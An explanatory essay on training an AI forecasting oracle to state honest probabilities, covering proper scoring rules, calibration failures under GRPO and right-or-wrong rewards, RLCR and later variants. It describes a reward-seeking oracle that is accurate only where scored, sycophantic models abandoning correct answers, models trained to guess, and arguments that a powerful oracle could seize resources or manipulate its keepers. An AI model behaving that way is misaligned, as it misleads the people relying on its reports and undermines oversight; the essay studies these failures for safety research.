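# Training an AI Oracle to Report Honest Probabilities About What It Will Observe

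## What an honest predicting oracle is

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion. A predicting oracle answers only questions about how likely some future event is, and it gives each answer as a probability.

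An honest predicting oracle states the probability it actually holds. This is hard to train for, because training rewards some answers over others, and the answer that earns the most reward may not be the one the system's own beliefs support.

### A rain gauge and its oracle

Suppose a small weather station has a thermometer, a barometer, a wind gauge and a rain gauge. Each evening an oracle receives the station's record up to that hour and states the probability that the rain gauge will register rain the next day. The US National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* counts precipitation as measurable from 0.01 inch upward, at a given point and during a specified period. Here the point is the station's rain gauge, and the period runs from midnight to midnight. The Glossary of Meteorology's *probability of precipitation (POP)* distinguishes the chance of rain at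 a point from the chance of rain somewhere in a larger area, such as the county.

The gauge's reading is an observation, meaning a recorded reading or event that the oracle, or the system that scores it, will later receive. The oracle's report is the probability it states, such as 70%. Its belief is the probability its own model of the world gives, whether or not it states that number.

The observation is the gauge's reading, not the rain itself. If a leaf blocks the funnel, the gauge will show nothing in a downpour, and an oracle that has noticed signs of a blockage should report a low probability. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI weather reporter's wind gauge jams at "no wind" and its answers are checked against a different station. A capable system will then disregard the jammed gauge and infer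 the wind from its other measurements. In both cases, a good answer depends on which reading the scorer will receive.

To build the oracle, engineers start with a neural network, which is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, the weights. The input is the evening's record as a row of figures. The network multiplies and adds its way through them and puts out a number between 0 and 1, which is the report. The next day's reading comes in, and a program computes a penalty: the squared gap between the report and the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry gauge. (Forecasters know this as the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's belief gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome.)

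Suppose the network reported 0.40 and rain came. The penalty is 0.60 squared, or 0.36. An algorithm then works out how a slight change in each weight would have changed the penalty. Perhaps a larger weight on "pressure has fallen since noon" would have raised the report to 0.41 and cut the penalty to 0.348, so the algorithm raises that weight a little. It adjusts the other weights in the same way, moves on to the next evening in the record, and repeats this many thousands of times. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the same loop for language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots. A language model puts a probability on every possible next word, and the penalty is larger when it gave a lower probability to the word that came next.

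In a small network trained only on this station's data, report and belief can hardly differ, because the calculation ends in one number and that number is the report. They can differ more easily in a language model, which has learned a lot from its training text about weather fronts, but also about farmers and what they like to hear. Its internal calculations may contain information that points to 80% while it writes "30%".

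### Honest, truthful, calibrated

A report is honest when it matches the oracle's belief, even if the belief is wrong. Suppose the barometer has drifted and now reads too high. High readings normally go with dry weather, so on some evenings the oracle believes there is a 10% chance that the gauge will register rain, but it registers rain after half of them. The oracle's reports of 10% are honest but inaccurate. Friedl and colleagues give a football example, in which a referee wrongly thinks that the linesmen have taken bribes, discounts their accurate signal, and sincerely rules a good goal offside.

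An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, whatever the oracle believes. Suppose an oracle believes the chance of rain is 20%, but tells farmers in a drought that it is 100% because that is what they hope to hear. If it rains, the answer was truthful by luck. It also scored better than an honest answer, with a penalty of 0 instead of 0.64. But if 20% is the right probability, the flattering answer has an average penalty of 0.80 and the honest one 0.16, so an oracle shouldn't be judged on a single forecast.

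An oracle is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gives 70% happen. If the gauge registers rain on 30% of days, an oracle that reports 30% every evening is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone deciding when to cut hay. Suppose another oracle, facing the same overall rate of rain, reports 90% on a quarter of evenings and 10% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies. It is also calibrated, but its average penalty is 0.09, while the constant report's is 0.21. Calibration also doesn't guarantee honesty. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could achieve calibration "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", whatever its own confidence.

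The hardest case to catch is an oracle that is accurate only on predictions that are scored. For example, there might be another rain gauge over the hill whose readings never reach the scoring program. The oracle gives excellent probabilities for the station's gauge, but for the hill gauge it gives whatever number the person asking seems to want. Such a model is a reward-seeker, meaning that it gives the answer it expects to earn reward. Its record on the station's gauge can look exactly like an honest oracle's, so more scoring of that gauge will not expose it.

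The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, have proposed an oracle of this general type. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the words differently, using "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic all at once, though it allows that an honest predictor can be mistaken because it lacks data or computing power. This combined definition makes sense as a design target but is too coarse for diagnosing a failure, because the oracle with the drifted barometer needs a new barometer, while the reward-seeker needs different training.

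### What it means to credit a network with a belief

All of this depends on the word "belief", and some researchers doubt that it fits. The most workable reading is that a system has a belief if treating it as having one lets an observer predict what it will do. For the rain-gauge oracle, this would mean that an observer could use a single probability, such as 80%, to predict the probability it states, its advice on whether to postpone a picnic, and its choice when someone offers it a bet.

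Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen calling for a yes-or-no decision. They then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For decision *j* their model was

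logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The positive β forces a higher z always to make "yes" more likely. The constants are the same for every case; only z varies from case to case. If the model has nothing like a belief, no choice of z will fit its answers well.

It fitted the strong models well. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability answers to predict the decisions, and from the decisions to predict the probability answers. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of z. Weak models did much worse, and their decisions shifted with the wording. For example, a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one otherwise is worth taking above a probability of one third, so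 it should lead to the same decisions as an instruction to act above one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the question was worded as a bet.

That is fairly good news for anyone who hopes to learn a model's beliefs by asking for them. But the number z comes entirely from the model's outputs, so a model that shaded its forecasts and decisions in the same direction would look as coherent as an honest one. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that these are beliefs. They also found, in two models, that about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning the model happened to write beforehand. A belief in this sense may therefore belong more to one run of the model than to the model itself.

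Two years earlier, Keeling and Street thought it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence but found the evidence inconclusive. They worried more that the methods for measuring confidence might fail to track it even if it really exists. Researchers ask the model for a number, ask it the same question 100 times and count the answers, or read off the probability it assigns to the word "True", and any of these methods might fail in this way. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look inside the network instead, and set four conditions for calling an internal pattern belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use matters a good deal for an oracle, because a pattern that tracks rain but plays no part in producing the model's answers would be a poor candidate for what the model believes.

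*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) provides more awkward evidence. The researchers chose five well-established propositions, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and pressed 16 models to abandon them without offering relevant counter-evidence. Some models agreed that Barcelona was the capital after the researchers persuaded them that they were friends and that friendship required trust. Newer models held out longer, but no proposition survived every conversation. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that these commitments were not core beliefs, which is a narrower claim than that the models have no beliefs. The experiment also does not show whether the pressure changed what the models believed or only what they reported. Either way, the result is a reason to keep an oracle's exchanges short, with only a weather record as input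 and a probability as output.

A modest notion of belief is enough for training. Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings and make no claims about minds or consciousness.

### Why people want one

The obvious use for such an oracle is forecasting. It can give people a trustworthy probability of rain, of a drug trial succeeding or of a bridge failing, and leave the decision to them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for its version, Scientist AI: helping human scientists, helping to build later AI systems more safely, and acting as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

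Honesty matters most when the oracle is used as a guardrail. Suppose an AI agent that manages a reservoir proposes to open a sluice gate. A program first queries the oracle for the probability that the river gauge downstream will pass the flood mark if the gate opens, and the probability if it stays shut. If opening the gate adds more risk than a threshold that people have set, the program blocks the plan. If the oracle estimates 30% but reports 1%, the program may fail to block a plan that causes a flood. A good record on everyday forecasts is only limited evidence that the oracle will be honest here, because disasters are rare and few forecasts about them will have been scored.

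The hope that a question-answering AI would be safer than one that acts predates today's language models. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this idea for a superintelligent system. It considered physical confinement, ways to measure the oracle's accuracy, and the danger that the oracle would persuade its keepers to do what it wanted, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky was less hopeful, arguing in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimiser that does not share human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". As LessWrong summarises the argument, finding the few correct beliefs among the many wrong ones is already the pursuit of a goal, and more computing power serves that goal, so a strong enough oracle would have a reason to seize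 resources.

Some of the later work answers Yudkowsky by proposing a different kind of system. A taxonomy that Luke Muehlhauser published in 2012 already included the "Predictor", which takes in data and gives probabilities for future data, with no goals of its own. The rain-gauge oracle is a Predictor. The 2025 Scientist AI paper made a non-agentic predictor the centre of a research plan, and the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a formal argument for its safety. Bengio and colleagues say that earlier researchers tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they want to train the system inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. So far they offer a theorem under stated assumptions, and important parts of the design exist only as requirements.

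### Why start with observations

A program can check the oracle's report against the rain gauge, whose reading doesn't depend on what the oracle reported or what anyone hoped for. No person has to grade the answers. Human graders make mistakes, and a model can learn to produce what they will approve of, so removing them avoids both problems. This method also scales easily, since a thousand weather stations, at one question each per day, provide answers to 365,000 questions a year.

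Human forecasters have worked under this arrangement for decades. The US Weather Bureau began issuing probabilities of precipitation nationwide in 1966. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters in American programmes could give reliable probabilities of this kind, which in meteorology means calibrated ones.

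The arrangement fails in three cases. First, the answer may come too late to train on, as when someone asks how much rain the gauge will collect in the 2060s. Second, the question may be about a latent fact, one that the people asking cannot observe and so cannot use to score answers, such as the hours of sunshine at a station with no instrument to record them. Third, the report may change the event, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, a forecast of flooding may lead engineers to open the sluices early, so that the river stays below the mark.

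## Choosing a reward that makes the true probability the best answer

Forecasting tomorrow's rain avoids those three problems. The result arrives within a day, a gauge records it, and the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. Engineers still have to choose a formula that turns a report and a reading into a reward, and several sensible-looking formulas would teach the oracle to report something other than its belief.

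### Five rewards for one forecast

Suppose the oracle believes there is a 70% chance that the gauge will register rain. The table shows its average reward for each of four possible reports, if that belief is right.

| Reward | Report 0.4 | Report 0.5 | Report 0.7 | Report 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.79 | −0.69 | −0.61 | −∞ |
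| Linear reward | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Right-or-wrong mark (half a mark for exactly 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agreement with a judge who thinks 40% | 0 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

When the true probability of rain is 0.7, a report of 0.7 under the negative Brier score loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. The average loss is 0.21, and any other report loses more on average. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened. Its average is also highest for a report of 0.7, and a report of 1.0 incurs an infinite loss if it doesn't rain.

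The linear reward is the probability that the report gave to whatever happened. If the oracle believes the chance of rain is 70%, the honest report earns 0.58 on average and a report of 1.0 earns 0.70. Raising the report by 0.1 gains 0.1 on rainy days and loses 0.1 on dry ones, so at this belief it gains 0.04 on average, whatever the starting report. An oracle trained this way would report 100% for every belief above one half and 0% for every belief below it.

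A right-or-wrong score gives one point if the reported probability falls on the correct side of 0.5, so reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1.0 all score the same. On average, the true probability scores no better or worse than any other report on the same side of 0.5, so any other pressure in training, however slight, will determine which number the oracle reports.

In the last row, a human judge replaces the gauge. The judge thinks the chance of rain is 40% and penalises the squared difference between 40% and the oracle's report. The oracle therefore scores best by reporting 40%, regardless of what it believes or what the gauge later records.

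### Why the Brier and logarithmic scores are proper

Write b for the belief and r for the report. The expected Brier penalty is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The term b(1 − b) measures how unpredictable the weather is, given what the oracle knows. The oracle's report affects only (r − b)², which is smallest when r = b. In the example, b(1 − b) is 0.21 whatever the oracle reports, and a report of 1.0 adds 0.09.

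The expected logarithmic score is b ln r + (1 − b) ln(1 − r). Its derivative with respect to r is b/r − (1 − b)/(1 − r), which is positive when r < b, zero when r = b, and negative when r > b. The expected score is therefore again highest only at the honest report, r = b.

The two scores differ greatly in how much they penalize misreporting rare events. If an oracle believes an event has probability 0.7 but reports 0.5, its expected penalty rises by 0.04 under the Brier score and about 0.08 under the logarithmic score. If it believes a dam has a 1% chance of failing but reports 0.01%, its expected penalty rises by about 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.036 under the logarithmic score, over 300 times as much. This difference matters seriously for an oracle that guards against disasters, though experiments are needed to determine which proper score trains the best forecaster.

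All proper scores come from one construction. Draw any convex curve G over the beliefs from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upwards like a bowl. For a report r, draw the tangent to the curve at r. If it rains, pay the height of that tangent at 1; if the gauge stays dry, pay its height at 0. In symbols:

- reward if it rains: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
- reward if it stays dry: G(r) − rG′(r)

An oracle that believes b and reports r expects a reward of G(r) + (b − r)G′(r), which is the height at b of the tangent to G drawn at r. A convex curve is never below its tangents, so this reward is at most G(b), and the oracle gets G(b) by reporting r = b. Conversely, the highest expected reward under any proper score is a convex function of belief, because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines.

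The Brier score comes from G(r) = −r(1 − r), and the logarithmic score from G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). The right-or-wrong mark comes from a V-shaped curve. The right arm of the V is straight, so all reports above 0.5 share one tangent and get the same score. The mark is proper only in the weak sense that the honest report ties with others for the highest expected score. An oracle needs a strictly proper score, one whose curve has no straight stretches, so that only the honest report has the highest expected score. The linear reward does not come from any convex curve.

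### When the training algorithm spoils a proper score

The theorem assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. When it does, as with the flood forecast, a proper score may favour a dishonest report. The theorem also assumes that the system maximises its expected score. This second assumption can fail because of the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

The small rain network outputs a number, so an algorithm can calculate directly how each weight affects the penalty. A language model writes "70%" as text, which can't be adjusted by a slight amount, so engineers use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and an algorithm makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then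 divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that that division can ruin calibration. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with a hidden rate of "yes". They then trained a minimal model to choose a report from 0.01 to 0.99, using the logarithmic score as the reward. Under GRPO, the model learned to report 0.99 wherever the true rate was above one half and 0.01 wherever it was below. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. The same thing happened when a real language model predicted whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

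Once most of the sampled reports lie above 0.5, their scores vary more on dry days than on rainy ones. GRPO therefore divides the dry-day rewards by a larger number, so they count for less. If the dry-day spread is twice the rainy-day spread, an oracle that believes the probability of rain is 0.7 does best to report (0.7/1) ÷ (0.7/1 + 0.3/2), or about 0.82. As its reports rise, the imbalance grows and the best report rises further. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows more generally that the division shifts the best report whenever the spreads differ between outcomes. Depending on the spreads, this may produce overconfidence, underconfidence or a shift from one outcome to another. Leaving out the division fixes this particular fault.

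### What ordinary training rewards

Language models go through several stages of training, and none of the usual ones rewards an honest probability of rain.

Pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, comes closest. It uses the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, but it scores predictions of what somebody wrote rather than what happened. If 40% of passages about evenings like this one go on to say that rain is coming, 40% is the best prediction of the text, even if rain follows 70% of the time.

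Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted only to true statements will still generate false ones. They relate writing to a yes-or-no test in which the model must tell valid statements from random errors, and show that it makes errors in writing at least roughly twice as often as on the test. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell the right date from a wrong one for someone it has not read about. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

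The next stage is often preference training. People compare pairs of answers, engineers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model's reward is now approval, as in the last row of the table. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this bias, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

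Even a small reward for approval can shift the best report, because the Brier penalty changes little near the honest report. If half the reward is the Brier score on the gauge and half is agreement with the judge who thinks 40%, the best report moves from 0.7 to 0.55. If the judge instead has no opinion about the weather but likes confident forecasts, and this adds 0.02 to the reward for each extra 0.1 of stated confidence, the best report moves from 0.7 to 0.8.

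One would expect such a reward to produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Models in the experiment by Sokol and colleagues behaved this way when, for the sake of a friendship, they gave up the correct answer that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The experiment did not trace this behaviour to preference training.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. But it also cites a 2023 finding that models trained on human preferences state confidences that are better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to the words of their answers. So some usable information about confidence survives preference training, at least when someone asks for it.

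A third kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual way to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues compare it to an exam that gives no credit for a blank. They asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and "I don't know" always scores 0, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight of the most widely cited language model tests that score answers this way, so developers who compete on those tests have a reason to train models to guess.

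Right-or-wrong marking can also distort probabilities directly. Suppose the model answers "rain" on a fraction r of its attempts and "dry" on the rest. Its expected mark is br + (1 − b)(1 − r), which is the linear reward again, so training pushes r towards 1 whenever b is above one half. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues from theory that this reward inherently produces overconfidence. Damani and colleagues found that, after right-or-wrong training, nearly all of their model's stated confidences on a set of factual questions lay between 0.9 and 1.0, while 63% of its answers were correct.

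The wording of a language model's answers gives users little warning of this. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but hedging scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Some questions left out information needed to answer them, and only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these named an assumption or pointed out the gap.

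### Subtracting the stated probability from the mark

A simple way to fix the right-or-wrong mark is to subtract the probability the model gave to the answer it sampled, and use the result as the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works and credits the observation to the developer of an open-source decision model.

Suppose the model currently gives "rain" a probability of 0.4, but rain follows 70% of such evenings. When it answers "rain", it earns 0.6 if it rains and −0.4 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.30. When it answers "dry", it earns 0.4 if it stays dry and −0.6 if it rains, for an average of −0.30. Training therefore makes "rain" more likely. Once the probability reaches 0.7, both answers earn zero on average, and training no longer shifts the probability on average.

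The general argument takes one line. Let pₐ be the probability of answer a, let cₐ be 1 if that answer proves right and 0 otherwise, and let ∇ stand for the rate of change with respect to the network's weights. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, changes the weights on average in the direction

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step uses p∇ln p = ∇p. The final sum is the Brier score summed over all the answers, so on average training follows half its negative gradient. With only two answers, the sum counts the same gap twice, which cancels the factor of one half.

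The algorithm treats each reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains pₐ. The honest result comes from this update rule, and the reward alone does not guarantee it. A model that had worked out the reward formula and chose its probabilities to maximize the reward would have a reason to understate its confidence. With a belief of 0.7 it would report 0.6, because subtracting pₐ lowers the reward for confident answers.

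The method is most useful when people only learn whether the chosen answer was right. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a legal office that sends a letter to one department and finds out whether that department was the right one, but not which department was right if it wasn't. With a rain gauge, engineers learn whether each of the two possible answers was right, so they can use the Brier score directly and avoid sampling noise.

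### RLCR: paying for a correct answer and an honest confidence

Many questions have no fixed list of answers for an oracle to spread its probabilities over. Damani and colleagues therefore trained models to write an answer together with a confidence that the answer is right. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

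c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence; a wrong one earns 0 at zero confidence and −1 at full confidence.

The two terms could conflict. If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, a model could avoid it most reliably by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this, the model collapsed into giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

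The mark for correctness prevents this, provided the penalty is bounded. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q = p, the expected RLCR reward is p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. If the model believes rain is 70% likely, answering "rain" at 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.09 for answering "dry" at 0.3.

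With a logarithmic penalty the same sum is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative until p reaches about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it beats an honest attempt whenever the model's best answer has less than a 65% chance of being right. In general, if S(p,1) is the penalty on a right answer and S(p,0) the penalty on a wrong one, the mark for correctness must be at least S(p,1) − S(p,0) for every p. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite mark is large enough.

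Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, or could pass by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic version, it learned to pass nearly every time and scored 0% accuracy, while under the Brier version it reached 34.4%. On real factual questions, the logarithmic version did not cause this collapse, though it did slightly worse than the Brier version on accuracy and calibration. These results don't count against the logarithmic score for the rain-gauge oracle, because the oracle cannot choose an easier question to be sure about.

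In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs of text. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A separate run used 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on the kind of question used in training, then on other kinds.

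| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | Calibration error, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
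| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training the model to report honest confidences barely reduced its accuracy on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse than it was before any training, and RLCR roughly halved the error. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large. Stated confidences missed the observed frequencies by 21 percentage points on average, so they would be a poor guide for deciding whether to open a sluice gate.

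Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the right-or-wrong model to write one reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model gave contradictory answers on different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 1. The results also depend on the starting model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

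### What the variants of 2026 changed

Under RLCR, a correct answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 if the model reports zero confidence, so an unsure model may gain no extra reward from being right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies agents that use tools such as web search, proposes multiplying the Brier penalty by one third, so that any correct answer earns at least 2/3 and any wrong one at most 0. Scaling the penalty doesn't change which confidence minimises it, so the honest confidence is still the best one to report. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that updates that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration, and optimises the two separately.

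A more stubborn problem is that models rarely state low confidences. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three models before any such training and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Wang and colleagues proved that the training update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model writes it, so a model that nearly always writes "0.95" learns very slowly that "0.3" would have earned a higher reward.

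RLCR training lowered the average calibration error of their model, Qwen3-8B, but did not make the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, the share of correct answers dropped by 39.1%, but average stated confidence dropped by only 9.7%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout 437 steps of training with a reward like RLCR's, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned that run only lightly, so it shows that the method can fail without careful tuning, but not that it always will.

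Wang and colleagues address this by teaching the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and calculate the fraction that are correct. Each answer's target confidence is the average of that fraction and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average target is still 0.6. The model learns to write these targets from training examples in which low and high values are equally common. This lowered the calibration error of all five methods they tried, including RLCR. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the errors fell from 0.24–0.48 to 0.17–0.19.

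In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, their reward subtracts a penalty for any gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, the penalty grows with the confidence in the reasoning. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.18 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and 0.16 on other questions, compared with 0.20. It also lost less accuracy than RLCR. A different starting model solved 59.5% of the mathematics problems after right-or-wrong training, 56.7% after RL-ARC and 52.1% after RLCR.

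However, RL-ARC's reward is no longer proper. The extra penalties fall more heavily on high confidences, so a model earns the most reward by stating a confidence below its belief. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a belief of 0.7 would do best by stating about 0.58. The measured improvement is real, but some of it may come from this downward bias offsetting the models' initial overconfidence. That would be a risky basis for an oracle, because the bias would remain after the overconfidence was gone.

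*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for a decision instead of a number. The question includes a threshold t, and the model either answers or abstains. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 0.7, a wrong answer loses 2.33, so answering has a positive expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is above 0.7. Multiplying these rewards by 1 − t, adding them up over every threshold below the stated confidence, and doubling the total gives RLCR's reward. Stating a confidence of 0.7 under RLCR therefore amounts to answering at every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at the rest.

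An earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds had failed because the model behaved the same way at all of them. He and colleagues traced this largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group of sampled answers contains only two different rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so the threshold has no effect on the training signal. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties during training. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% target.

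Thresholds also allow finer control than stated confidences. The RLCR model that He and colleagues tested wrote confidences only in steps of 0.1, whereas their own model responded to changes of 0.01 in the threshold. Both methods did poorly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about such facts, the larger version of each model fell short of the required accuracy by an average of about 37 percentage points.

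## Training on events whose outcomes are already known

A proper score can be computed only once the outcome is known, and a language model needs thousands of outcomes before its reports improve much. Waiting for them is slow, since a forecast about an election three months away can't be scored for three months. Researchers therefore mostly use events that have already happened and hide the outcomes from the model. The rain network learned the same way, from past evenings for which the station had already recorded the next day's readings.

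### From old news to a scored forecast

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, turned this idea into a procedure for world news. A second paper with the same lead authors supplies a good example. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, asked whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports, or a suspension of them, before 1 March 2026. The model had to answer from news published up to 15 January. Training on such a question goes like this:

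1. A program freezes an archive of dated news articles at the cutoff, 15 January, and writes a yes-or-no question about a later event using only what the archive contains.
2. The model receives the question, the rules for settling it, and relevant news from before the cutoff. Everything later stays hidden.
3. The model reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It makes several separate attempts, four in *Future-as-Label* and eight in the later paper.
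4. A separate language model, the resolver, reads news from after the cutoff and decides whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts. If it can't decide with confidence, the builders discard the question.
5. A program scores each probability against the resolver's verdict with a proper scoring rule.
6. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, strengthens the reasoning behind forecasts that scored above the group's average and weakens the rest.

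Suppose four attempts at the tariff question end in 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the verdict is no. Their logarithmic scores are −0.11, −0.22, −0.36 and −0.92, and the average is −0.40. The algorithm most strengthens the reasoning that led to 10%, even if 30% was the right probability. The error cancels only over many similar questions, because about 30% of the verdicts will be yes, and each yes heavily penalises a report of 10%.

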